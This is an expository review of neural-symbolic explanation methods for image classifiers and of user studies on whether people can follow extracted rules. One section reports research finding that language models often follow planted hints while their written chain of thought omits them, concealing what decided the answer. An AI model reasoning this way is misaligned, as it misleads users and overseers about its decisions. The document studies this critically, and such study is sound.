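The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A rule-learning program called FOLD-SE-M turns the table into default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. For example, a bird flies unless it is a penguin. To learn a rule for one class of images, FOLD-SE-M adds conditions that hold for many images in the class and few outside it. If the rule still covers some images from other classes, the program uses the same method to learn conditions that pick out those images, and these conditions become the rule's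 exceptions.

One rule in the paper has this form:

IF filter 54 is on AND filter 3 is off AND exception 1 does not apply, THEN class 2

With names for the filters and the class, it becomes:

IF bathtub AND NOT bed AND NOT exception 1, THEN bathroom

The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class. They replace all the layers after the last convolutional one, so the combined system classifies by these rules, and a reasoner can print the conditions that led to each answer. The rules explain the original network only to the extent that the two agree.

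### How well do the rules match the network?

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of scenes, with 5,000 images per class, and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They also tried it after retraining the networks with Elite BackProp, a method that strengthens a few filters for each class and suppresses the rest. The table gives averages over five runs. "Conditions" is the total number of conditions in the rules.

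| Images | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Fidelity after Elite BackProp | Conditions after Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| The same plus kitchen | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
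| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

The rules are a fair summary of the network when there are two kinds of room, but with ten kinds they give a different answer from the network on more than half the images. A developer who read them to find out why the network had called a photograph an office would often find that the rules gave it a different label.

Padalkar and colleagues think fidelity falls because more classes need more filters, and each filter loses information when the program reduces its output to on or off. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, since the rules match the network much better on 43 types of traffic sign than on ten types of room. The researchers point out that the signs have clear edges, while the rooms are hard even for the network to classify. The traffic-sign figure after Elite BackProp also varies between runs, with a standard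 deviation of 13 points.

NeSyFOLD still improved on ERIC, an earlier system that also extracts rules from filters. It averaged 78 percent fidelity and 120 conditions, compared with 70 percent and 211 for ERIC. Padalkar and colleagues took ERIC's results from earlier papers because its code is proprietary.

### Naming the filters

A rule about filter 54 is useless to most readers until somebody names the filter. One way to name it is to look at the images it responds to most strongly and write down what they have in common. This takes a lot of work, so NeSyFOLD includes a program that automates it.

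For each filter, the program takes the ten images with the highest norms and keeps only the regions where the filter responded. It compares these regions with a public collection of images in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. A concept's score is the share of each region that it fills, added up over the ten images and rescaled so that the scores sum to 1. The filter's name includes the top-scoring concept and any others within a set margin of it. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, and a margin of 0.1, the name is "cabinets1 door1". The numerals distinguish this filter from others with the same name.

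This scoring favours large objects. If a filter responds to lamps but the highlighted regions are 60 percent wall and 40 percent lamp, the top concept will be "wall". The names also come from the ten strongest responses, while the rules count a filter as on whenever it passes the threshold. In the example with norms of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the filter might respond at 8 to a bed and at 6 to a sofa, and the rule would count both photographs as containing a bed.

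Pascal Hitzler's research group, which also produced the warehouse experiment by Sarker and colleagues, takes a different approach called concept induction. It uses an ontology, a knowledge base that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. To name a unit, researchers give a program two groups of images, those that activate the unit strongly and those that do not, with a list of the objects in each image. As in the warehouse experiment, the program then searches for a description that fits the first group and not the second.

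This requires only lists of objects, not labelled pixels, and the ontology can supply a more general name, such as "tree" for a unit that responds to oaks and maples. But the name depends on the comparison images. If every photograph with a bed also has a pillow, the program cannot determine which object activates the unit. Researchers can check a proposed name by testing whether the unit responds to new photographs, including some with a pillow but no bed.

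Both approaches have a problem when a filter responds to several unrelated things, which Hitzler's group found in a 2017 study that Padalkar and colleagues cite. Suppose a filter responds to both cabinets and doors but is named "cabinets". The rule IF cabinets, THEN kitchen looks sensible, but it also applies to a hallway with a door. Adding "door" to the name is more accurate but makes the rule harder to understand, because a reader can't tell which of the two the filter found in a given photograph. Negative conditions are also affected, since NOT cabinets would actually mean that the photograph has neither cabinets nor doors.

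Padalkar and colleagues tested the names they gave filters by checking whether the named concept was visible where the filter had responded, using test images that the system classified correctly. Wider margins gave better results, partly because they put more concepts in a name, and a name passed if any one of its concepts was visible. Filters trained with Elite BackProp did better even though their names were shorter, which is stronger evidence that Elite BackProp produces more specific filters.

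Accurate names would also let people write their own rules. Padalkar and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that someone could add the rule IF sand AND water, THEN beach to a system that already has filters for sand and water, without retraining the network.

### Vision transformers

NeSyFOLD depends on filters that each respond to a local pattern, and many newer image classifiers have no such filters. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between all of them, collecting the result in a single summary vector. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) notes that researchers had tested most unit-naming methods on convolutional networks, with few or no experiments on transformers.

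Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, adapt the approach in a system called NeSyViT. They remove the transformer's final classification layer and replace it with a layer of 128 new units, each with an output between 0 and 1. They then train the network with three losses:

- A **contrastive loss** gives images of the same class similar patterns of outputs, and images of different classes different patterns.
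- An **entropy loss** pushes each output towards 0 or 1. An output of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and an output of 0.99 only about 0.06.
- A **sparsity loss** keeps most units near 0 for any given image.

After training, the program rounds every output to 0 or 1, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from the results as before. Rounding loses less information here than in NeSyFOLD because the outputs are already close to 0 or 1.

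For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the system needs just three rules, applied in order:

1. IF bed, THEN bedroom.
2. IF NOT (water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range), THEN bathroom.
3. IF refrigerator, THEN kitchen.

These rules classify 99 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 98 percent for an unmodified transformer. With ten kinds of room, the rules reach 94 percent and the unmodified transformer 76 percent. On the traffic signs, the rules reach 98 percent, one point below the transformer. Over all seven data sets, the rules are on average 5.14 points more accurate. The average rule set has about 12 conditions, compared with 36 for NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp.

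The rules apply in order, so the second rule covers only images without a bed. If such an image also shows nothing from a kitchen, bathroom is the only class left. This works in a test with three kinds of room, but a photograph of a beach would also be classified as a bathroom if it activated neither unit.

The names are also less reliable than in NeSyFOLD. Padalkar and Gupta looked at the images that most strongly activated the three units in these rules. One unit consistently responded to beds, but the two labeled with the long kitchen name and "refrigerator" responded to a mixture of things.

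The training may explain this, because the contrastive loss rewards units for separating classes, whether or not they match an object. The rule sets also contain almost exactly one rule per class, with two rules for two classes, ten for ten and 43 for 43. A unit that is on for nearly every bedroom and off for everything else may be detecting bedrooms as a whole, with "bed" as the nearest available name. In that case, the rule IF bed, THEN bedroom would show little more than that the network recognised a bedroom, and explaining how it did so would require examining the earlier layers.

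NeSyViT also changes the network during training so that rules will fit it, instead of extracting rules from the network as it was. The rules then make the decisions. Padalkar and Gupta give no figure for fidelity to the original transformer, but with ten kinds of room it can't be higher than 82 percent, because the two systems' accuracies differ by 18 points. The system may be a good replacement for the transformer, but a developer can't use its rules to find out what was wrong with the original.

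### Short rule sets and fidelity

People want short rule sets because long ones are hard to read, but the network's behaviour may depend on any condition that a program leaves out. Stan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which compact rule sets miss unusual cases and larger ones become unreadable.

Suppose a network sorts 100 photographs into bedrooms and other rooms. The rule IF bed, THEN bedroom agrees with the network on 90 of them. An exception for photographs that also show a hospital monitor corrects five more, and five further exceptions correct one each. Fidelity is 90 percent with one condition, 95 with two and 100 with seven. FOLD-SE-M has a setting for the smallest number of training examples that a rule may cover. If a developer sets it to five, the last five exceptions disappear. Another setting limits the ratio of wrong to right images that a rule may cover before the program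 looks for exceptions.

The experiments show this trade-off between short rules and fidelity less often than one might expect. When the network had to distinguish desert roads, forest roads and streets, Elite BackProp reduced NeSyFOLD's rules from 26 conditions to 7, and fidelity fell from 94 to 92 percent. For most other image sets in the NeSyFOLD paper, the shorter rules matched the network at least as well as the longer ones. NeuroRule's long rule sets were also hardly more accurate than its short ones.

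Rules can become shorter for two reasons. Some long rule sets contain conditions that fit chance patterns in the training data, and removing those conditions does no harm. Elite BackProp instead changes the network itself so that shorter rules can describe it. This is useful to a developer who is free to retrain, but not to an auditor who has to examine a network already in use.

High fidelity can also hide a bias that affects few people. Suppose a lender's network refuses 1 percent of applicants for an improper reason, and a rule set omits that reason but matches the network everywhere else. Its fidelity is still 99 percent, and a program that favours short rules is unlikely to add the missing one. Padalkar and colleagues expect experts to find biases in the rules at the top of the list, which cover the most training images, and then correct the training data. This should work for a confounder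 that affects a large share of the images, such as snow behind most of the wolves. A bias against a small group is more likely to be near the bottom, among the rules that a program drops first.

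## How does a system built around symbols explain its own decisions?

Rules extracted from a neural network can give different answers from the network itself. A developer can avoid this by building a system that has to base its decisions on named concepts, as in Greybox XAI. The explanation is then a symbolic trace, which records the concepts the system detected and the steps that led from them to the answer.

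### Concept bottleneck models

The simplest system of this kind is a concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis of the knee. A network estimates ten clinical findings from an X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, much smaller network receives only these ten values and computes the grade:

grade = *f*(*g*(*x*))

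Here *x* is the X-ray, *g* turns it into the ten findings, and *f* turns the findings into a grade. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer. Radiologists had already recorded the ten findings for these X-rays, but in many other fields someone would have to add these labels.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, *f* learns from the true findings. In the sequential version, it learns from *g*'s estimates. In the joint version, both parts learn together, and a weight *λ* sets how much errors in the concepts count compared with errors in the answer. They also built a model that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

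| Model | Error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In the joint version, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays and reduced it by 2.4 points on the birds. The models got about 3 percent of the bird attributes wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then tried to read the same attributes from its internal units, the error was about 9 percent. This suggests that a developer who knows which concepts matter should train the network to predict them instead of trying to extract them afterwards.

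The bird figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same attributes. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow received that label.

### Correcting a single concept

The answer depends only on the concept values, so a user can change one and see how the answer changes. Suppose the knee model detects a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as a flaw in the image. The radiologist can set "bone spur" to zero, and the model will recompute the grade. Changing a value can also explain a decision, for example by showing that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had estimated a normal joint space.

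Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the recorded labels. Correcting just two findings lowered the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before it improved much, partly because the researchers picked the groups at random. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, so the results assume that people would correct the concepts without making mistakes.

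A correction can also make predictions worse. When the researchers gave the concepts very little weight in joint training (*λ* = 0.01), replacing the estimates with the true findings slightly increased the error, because the second network had learned to work with distorted values.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier chooses the class from the caption alone. On the 20 classes the system most often got wrong, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points. However, the researchers took that concept from the correct class, so a user would have to know or suspect the answer to make the same correction.

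Changing a concept inside the model also does not show cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. The model could still use swelling to predict the grade, and the trace would correctly show that it did.

### Adding two handwritten digits

The second half of a bottleneck model may be hard to read. The knee model combines its ten findings in a three-layer network, so a radiologist can see which values went in but has to experiment to learn how they affect the grade. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepProbLog, a programming language that uses written rules for this step.

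Its standard example adds two handwritten digits. A network reads each image and assigns a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. The program contains one rule:

IF image one shows *M* AND image two shows *N*, THEN the sum is *M* + *N*

Suppose the network reads image one as 3 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1, and image two as 5 with probability 0.8 or 3 with probability 0.2. To find the probability that the sum is 8, the reasoner lists the pairs of digits that add up to 8. Only "3 and 5" and "5 and 3" have a probability above zero. It multiplies the two probabilities within each pair, since both readings must hold, and adds the results, since either pair will do:

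*P*(8) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The same calculation gives 0.18 for a sum of 6 and 0.08 for a sum of 10, so the system answers 8.

The trace can now give a reason for the answer, which is that image one shows a 3 and image two a 5. That reading accounts for 0.72 of the total probability of 0.74. DeepProbLog builds on an older language, ProbLog. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines an explanation as a minimal set of uncertain facts that, together with the rules, proves the conclusion. The most probable explanation is the natural one to show a user, but it can be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, if image one is really a sloppy 5 and image two a sloppy 3, the sum is still 8.

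Training needs only the sums as labels, because the formula also gives the effect of each reading on the answer. If the correct sum is 8, raising the probability of a 3 in the first image by 0.01 raises *P*(8) by 0.008. The same increase in the probability of a 5 raises it by only 0.002, so training pushes the network towards 3.

With about 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.20 percent of the sums right, compared with 93.46 percent for an ordinary network that had to learn addition as well. With 300 pairs, the figures were 67.19 and 23.64 percent, although DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs. Manhaeve and colleagues then reused the digit network for sums of two-digit numbers without further training, and it reached 93.36 percent. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 such sums reached 60.85 percent.

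### Finding a minimal reason

A sum of two digits has a short trace, but other decisions involve dozens of concepts, most of which make no difference to the answer. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) computes a minimal reason, a set of inputs that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are. Removing any input from the set breaks this guarantee.

In one of their examples, a system has to decide whether one handwritten binary number is greater than another. The first number is 000 (zero) and the second is 101 (five), so the answer is no. A network reads each of the six digits separately, and a rule compares the two numbers. The method works backwards from the answer:

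1. **Symbolic part.** A solver looks for the smallest set of digits that settles the comparison. Two are enough, the 0 at the start of the first number and the 1 at the start of the second. The first number can then be at most three and the second must be at least four.
2. **Neural part.** For those two images only, a program looks for pixels that fix the network's reading. It goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verification tool to check whether the reading could change if that pixel, and those already discarded, took any other values. If it could, the pixel stays in the reason.

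Only the symbolic step guarantees the smallest set. The three zeros of the first number would also settle the answer, since zero is never greater than anything, but all three would be needed. The solver picks the pair because it is smaller. In the neural step, the program finds a set from which it can remove nothing more, but removing pixels in a different order might have led to a smaller set. Paul and colleagues try removing dark pixels and those near the edges first, because they are less likely to matter.

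A minimal reason also shows what could have been different without changing the decision. *Π-NeSy* (2025) describes a system that produces "even if" statements alongside its justifications. In the binary example, one such statement could be that the first number would not be greater even if its last two digits were ones.

Paul and colleagues' largest test is a puzzle based on the game Pacman. The input is a picture of a 5 × 5 grid with a player, a flag and eight ghosts, and the system must find the length of the shortest path to the flag that avoids the ghosts. A network classifies each cell and a program computes the path. The system solved all the test puzzles, while an ordinary network solved 89 percent.

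The symbolic step explains why no shorter path exists by keeping only the player, the flag and the ghosts that block a shortcut. On average, this left between four and five of the 25 cells. The researchers then compared ways of choosing pixels, including SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each input contributed, without any guarantees.

| Method | Average pixels (of 10,000) | Average time |
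|---|---|---|
| Symbolic step, then pixels that guarantee the reading | 1,617 | 8 min 13 s |
| The same, but with a guarantee only for images close to the original | 1,033 | 10 min 4 s |
| Symbolic step, then SHAP | 1,728 | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole system | 456 | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on the ordinary network | 7,038 | 5 min 14 s |

The smallest explanation has only 456 pixels, but they are scattered over all 25 cells, and Paul and colleagues judge that it makes no sense. The other explanations are manageable because the symbolic step rules out most of the picture before anyone looks at individual pixels.

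The guarantee is only practical for small networks. The network that classifies the Pacman cells has a single layer of 128 units, and the ordinary networks in the study were too large for the verification tool. The two halves of the explanation also differ in how informative they are. Most people would accept "this ghost blocks the shortcut" as a reason. A list of 1,617 pixels shows which parts of the image were enough for the network to identify ghosts, a player and a flag, but not which visual features it associates with a ghost.

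### Concepts and rules from language models

Somebody has to label the concepts for a bottleneck model and write the rules for DeepProbLog. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2026), Sinha, Xiong and colleagues hand both jobs to language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their system classifies images in four steps:

1. A vision-language model lists what it finds in sample training images of each class, such as a grid-like pattern of fields for farmland.
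2. A language model uses these lists to propose symbols and combines up to three of them into a rule. It also rates how plausible each rule is, and the system drops those rated 0.7 or lower.
3. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates how likely it is that each symbol is present. A rule scores as high as its weakest symbol, and a class as high as its best rule.
4. The system takes a weighted average of this score and the score from a black-box model that classifies the image directly.

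In the paper's example, the black-box model scores a blood cell 0.48 for "basophil" and 0.52 for "eosinophil", two types of white blood cell. The best basophil rule scores 0.95. With equal weights, the combined basophil score is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.715, and the system changes the answer to "basophil".

The sample images keep the rules tied to things a photograph can show. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, gave its language model only the names of the classes. For basophils, it produced a rule that required the "presence of allergic response", which is medically sound but not visible in a picture of a cell.

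On satellite photographs, one black-box model was right 41.3 percent of the time on its own, 48.0 percent with Symbol-LLM's rules and 57.3 percent with Concept-RuleNet's. On blood cells, the same model's accuracy rose from 11.6 to 18.1 percent, while random guessing among the eight cell types would score about 12.5 percent. Even at 18.1 percent, most of the explanations would accompany a wrong answer.

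The fourth step weakens the explanation. Suppose the rules score 0.6 for farmland and 0.5 for forest, while the black-box model gives 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, farmland gets 0.4 and forest 0.65. The system answers "forest" even though its highest-scoring rule supports farmland, and a printed forest rule would leave out the main reason. The black-box model's score also matters in practice. When Sinha and colleagues raised the weight of the rules from 0.7 to 0.9 on the satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 57.3 to 48.0 percent. Koh and colleagues had warned about such side channels, because changing a concept no longer isolates its effect when there is also a direct route from image to answer.

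Other designs leave the final step entirely to a program. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), a large pretrained model lists the objects in a picture and a program answers a question about them. When the system wrongly answered "rubber", the researchers looked through the list and found that the model had mistaken the material of a green cylinder. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic puzzle into symbols and a solver works out the answer. The solver reasons soundly, but it will solve a different puzzle if the translation is wrong.

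### A language model's own written reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can look just like a symbolic trace, but no rule forces the answer to follow from it. DeepProbLog's addition rule can only return 7 when it receives a 3 and a 4, whereas a language model can write "3 + 4" and then answer 8.

The text may also leave out what decided the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, depending on which of the 12 models was tested. Earlier work that Young cited found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

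When a model follows a hint but gives other reasons for its answer, its explanation conceals the bias. People who see only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint, since a keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of the answers. The exact rates depend on how the cases are judged, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The best models still mentioned the hint most of the time, so their reasoning is useful evidence about their decisions, though not a record of the computation.

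Developers who want a trace in plain language can avoid this problem by using sentence templates. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) describes a system that recognises hand and robot actions and fills in a template for each one, stating for example that the manipulator approached the object and touched it. The sentences are stiff, but they contain only what is in the trace.

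### What the trace leaves out

A symbolic trace shows exactly how the system gets from concepts to an answer but, like Greybox XAI's explanations, does not show how the network arrived at the concepts. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note this limit in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They regard such systems as interpretable only if the reasoning is not too complex and the network's symbols have the meanings intended by the people who wrote the rules, which training does not guarantee.

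The trace also has to exist when the system makes its decision. If developers use rules only as a penalty during training, the finished network has no separate symbolic step to record. In other systems, each step contains an opaque part. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) gives the example of NLProlog, which prints a readable proof but uses a neural network to judge whether two phrases are similar enough for a step to succeed.

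*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a drug factory where a language model rates the severity of a contamination. An auditor will want to know why the rating happened at that point, what evidence led to it and whether the system followed the formal rules. The trace covers the timing and the rules, but the auditor has to rely on the language model's own account of the evidence.

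The gap matters for finding bias, because a trace can only include things that have a name in the system. Koh and colleagues tested their bird models on this kind of problem by pasting each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, during training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2 percent. The bottleneck helped because species with different backgrounds share attributes like black wings, so the background predicts the attributes less well than it predicts the species.

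But the joint model still got nearly half the birds wrong, and it got about 7 percent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent on the original photographs. Some of the increase may come from the pasting itself. Where the background caused an error, the trace would show a wrong wing colour or beak shape. The forest path could not appear in the trace, because the background is not one of the 112 concepts.

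## Can people without technical training follow these explanations and spot a biased rule?

Advocates of neural-symbolic explanations assume that people can follow rules because they themselves reason with words and concepts. Research on how people explain things to each other partly supports this assumption, since rules have some but not all of the qualities of everyday explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective, causal and social.

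### What a rule gives people

Suppose a lender's network refuses an applicant, and the extracted rule is IF income is below €30,000 AND the applicant has lived at the current address for less than two years, THEN refuse.

The applicant probably wants a contrast, such as why the lender refused them instead of approving them, or why it approved their neighbour but not them. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that contrasts are also easier to explain, because the answer only has to cover the difference between two cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes them as promising for people affected by automated decisions for a similar reason, but notes that philosophers disagree about how much contrastive theories add.

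A single rule can show why an applicant was refused without showing what would have changed the decision. The applicant might conclude that two years at the same address would have been enough, but a second rule may refuse anyone on a low income who already has a loan. To know what would have worked, the applicant needs the other rules too, or a program that searches them.

People also expect an explanation to give one or two reasons, not every cause. A short rule meets that expectation, but a rule-learning program chooses conditions by how well they separate the training examples. These may not be the conditions the applicant would find most informative.

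Rules are weakest at explaining causes. Miller reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself. The loan rule describes a regularity in the network's decisions but does not explain why a recent move should make someone a worse borrower.

A printed rule, unlike a person explaining a decision, cannot adapt to what the reader already believes. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversation helps, with 60 people who were not AI experts. One third discussed an explanation with a chatbot trained for this purpose, one third used a general chatbot and one third read written material. The first group's understanding improved most. The explanations highlighted important parts of the input and contained no rules, but a reader of the loan rule might also benefit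 from asking questions.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand and set them in an imaginary world, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. A system recommended food to aliens in one version and medicine in the other. A rule might recommend vegetables for an alien who was grumpy on a rainy day.

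With the rules in front of them, participants worked out a recommendation, checked one the system had made, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make that recommendation right or wrong. The researchers measured how long participants took, how accurate they were, and how easy they found the rules.

In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each extra line of rules added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to people's response time in the two settings and slightly lowered their ratings. Accuracy changed much less than response time.

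Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across all the tasks and in both settings. They sometimes created a new concept by giving a combination of conditions its own name, then used that name in later rules. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions every time, although the researchers had expected the names to save readers from working through the same long condition again.

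Rules about internal features are hard for people without technical training to follow. NeSyFOLD, for example, gives a filter a name like "cabinets1 door1", and the reader has to learn what this new concept means before using the rule.

Explanations may be easier to follow when they use familiar concepts. Confalonieri and colleagues' Trepan Reloaded (2019) adds an ontology to TREPAN, which imitates a network with a decision tree. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a user study of Trepan Reloaded found explanations easier to understand when their structure resembled people's understanding of the data. This is compatible with Lage and colleagues' finding, because they invented their concepts for the experiment, while an ontology can supply concepts that readers already have.

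### Rules compared with weights

The main alternative to a rule is a list of weights, which shows how strongly each attribute counts for or against an answer. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two using one network that rated wines and another that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each network used six attributes. The rules came from a small decision tree fitted to the network, and the weights from a linear model. The researchers called the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge.

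Each of the 340 online participants saw an explanation made of rules, weights or a mixture of the two. They first predicted the network's answer in 40 cases. In another 40, they tried to reverse its answer by changing one attribute as little as possible. The explanation was visible in some trials, and in others participants had to remember it.

When people could see the rules, they correctly predicted the network's answer for 78.7 percent of the mushrooms and 74.8 percent of the wines, where guessing would give 50 percent. From memory, they got 63.9 percent right for both. One student in a smaller preliminary study described comparing a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. Weights were easier to remember, and people who had learned them got 72.3 percent of the wines right from memory. But weights worked less well for mushrooms, where people got only 65.6 percent right even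 when they could see the weights. Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the effects of mushroom attributes do not simply add together.

The rules agreed with the network in 90 percent of the cases, so anyone who applied them perfectly would have scored 90 percent. Participants scored 11 to 15 points lower, although the trees were at most three levels deep. The participants were also a selected group, because the researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check.

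People found it even harder to reverse the answer. For wines, they succeeded in 26.8 percent of trials with rules and 43.6 percent with weights. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. The poor result for rules matters because this task tests the kind of contrast people want from an explanation.

The readers were only partly to blame. People who had seen rules tended to make small changes, probably because they were aiming for the rule's threshold. Suppose a rule puts the threshold for alcohol at 11 percent, but the network changes its answer only at 12. Someone who raises the alcohol from 10.8 to 11.1 percent has followed the rule correctly but still fails to change the network's answer. Rawshan and colleagues' computer model of the participants did better when it made larger changes, which suggests that the thresholds in the explanations often differed from the network's.

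### Finding a bias in an image classifier

None of these participants had to find a fault in a rule. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this with an image classifier. Its system finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the classifier's answer, and treats each one as on or off. For each feature, it then blurs parts of the photograph until it finds a region that switches the feature off when blurred. The user sees these regions highlighted and has to work out what they have in common.

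The study included 465 people after screening. They saw photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. Then they predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs without explanations. Geng and colleagues also tested ACE and CRAFT, two earlier methods that find visual concepts in a network. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over three sessions.

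| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (a biased classifier) | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.5% | 85.3% |
| Otter or beaver (a strategy that is hard to guess) | 89.0% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 98.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox (the classifier's mistakes) | 85.7% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.8% |

VisionLogic helped most in the task with the biased classifier, where its users' advantage over every other group was statistically significant. In the last two sessions, they correctly predicted at least 90 percent of the answers. For otters and beavers, they did significantly better than users of ACE and CRAFT. None of the explanations helped with the foxes, and an earlier study of CRAFT had the same result.

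This is good evidence that people can learn a biased pattern from explanations based on concepts. But they only had to predict what the classifier would do. Someone could learn that the classifier labels images with snow as "wolf" without considering whether snow is a good reason for that label. The results for ACE and CRAFT show that finding concepts in a network is not enough to help people understand it.

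### Liking an explanation and making better decisions

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to how much it helps them. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or refuse eight loan applications. Some had no help, some saw a model's recommendation, and the rest saw the recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation. One kind was an IF–THEN rule, chosen so that the model would give the same answer in at least 95 percent of the cases it covered. The researchers deliberately included three applications that the model got wrong.

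Participants found the explanations fairly easy to understand, rating them 3.67 out of 5 on average. But no kind of explanation improved their decisions enough to meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would reverse the model's answer, came closest, although people found them harder to understand than a chart of weights.

Twelve people called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve found them hard to understand, with complaints that the rules gave no reasoning. This complaint matches Miller's finding that people want to know the cause behind a regularity.

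In Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), *CoProNN*, participants had to identify five species of wild bee. One group saw only a classifier's answer, while the other also saw which of three concepts, such as "fuzzy orange", the system had found and which were absent. Of the 34 people who saw explanations, 59 percent said they had needed no help to understand them, and 62 percent said the explanations helped them understand causality. But they correctly identified only slightly more bees, an average of 8.24 out of ten compared with 8.05 for the 41 people without explanations.

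### Relying on wrong answers

In the bee study, the classifier misidentified two of the ten photographs each person saw. People who were given explanations accepted 16 of the 68 mistakes they saw (23.5 percent), compared with 24 of 82 (29.3 percent) for people without explanations. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that concepts help people spot errors. The difference is consistent with that conclusion, but with numbers this small it could easily be due to chance.

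Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of decision support for doctors in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but lowered trust. A long chain of rules could carry the same risk, since it gives a reader many steps that look sensible and little reason to doubt the first one.

Rules do not stand out as the worst option in direct comparisons. Cau and Spano describe an earlier study of stock trading, in which people followed a confident but mistaken system more often when it showed them similar past cases than when it gave rules or weights. In their own loan study, the model's stated confidence had a strong effect, and people agreed with the model more often when it was high. A developer who wants users to question a rule should therefore be careful about showing a high confidence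 score next to it.

### Confounders that nobody suspects

The wolf and husky example is so well known that a reader with some training may look for snow straight away. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user does not already suspect a particular cue.

They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a confounder (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class. For example, they put a tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a classifier as confounded if adding the confounder to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time.

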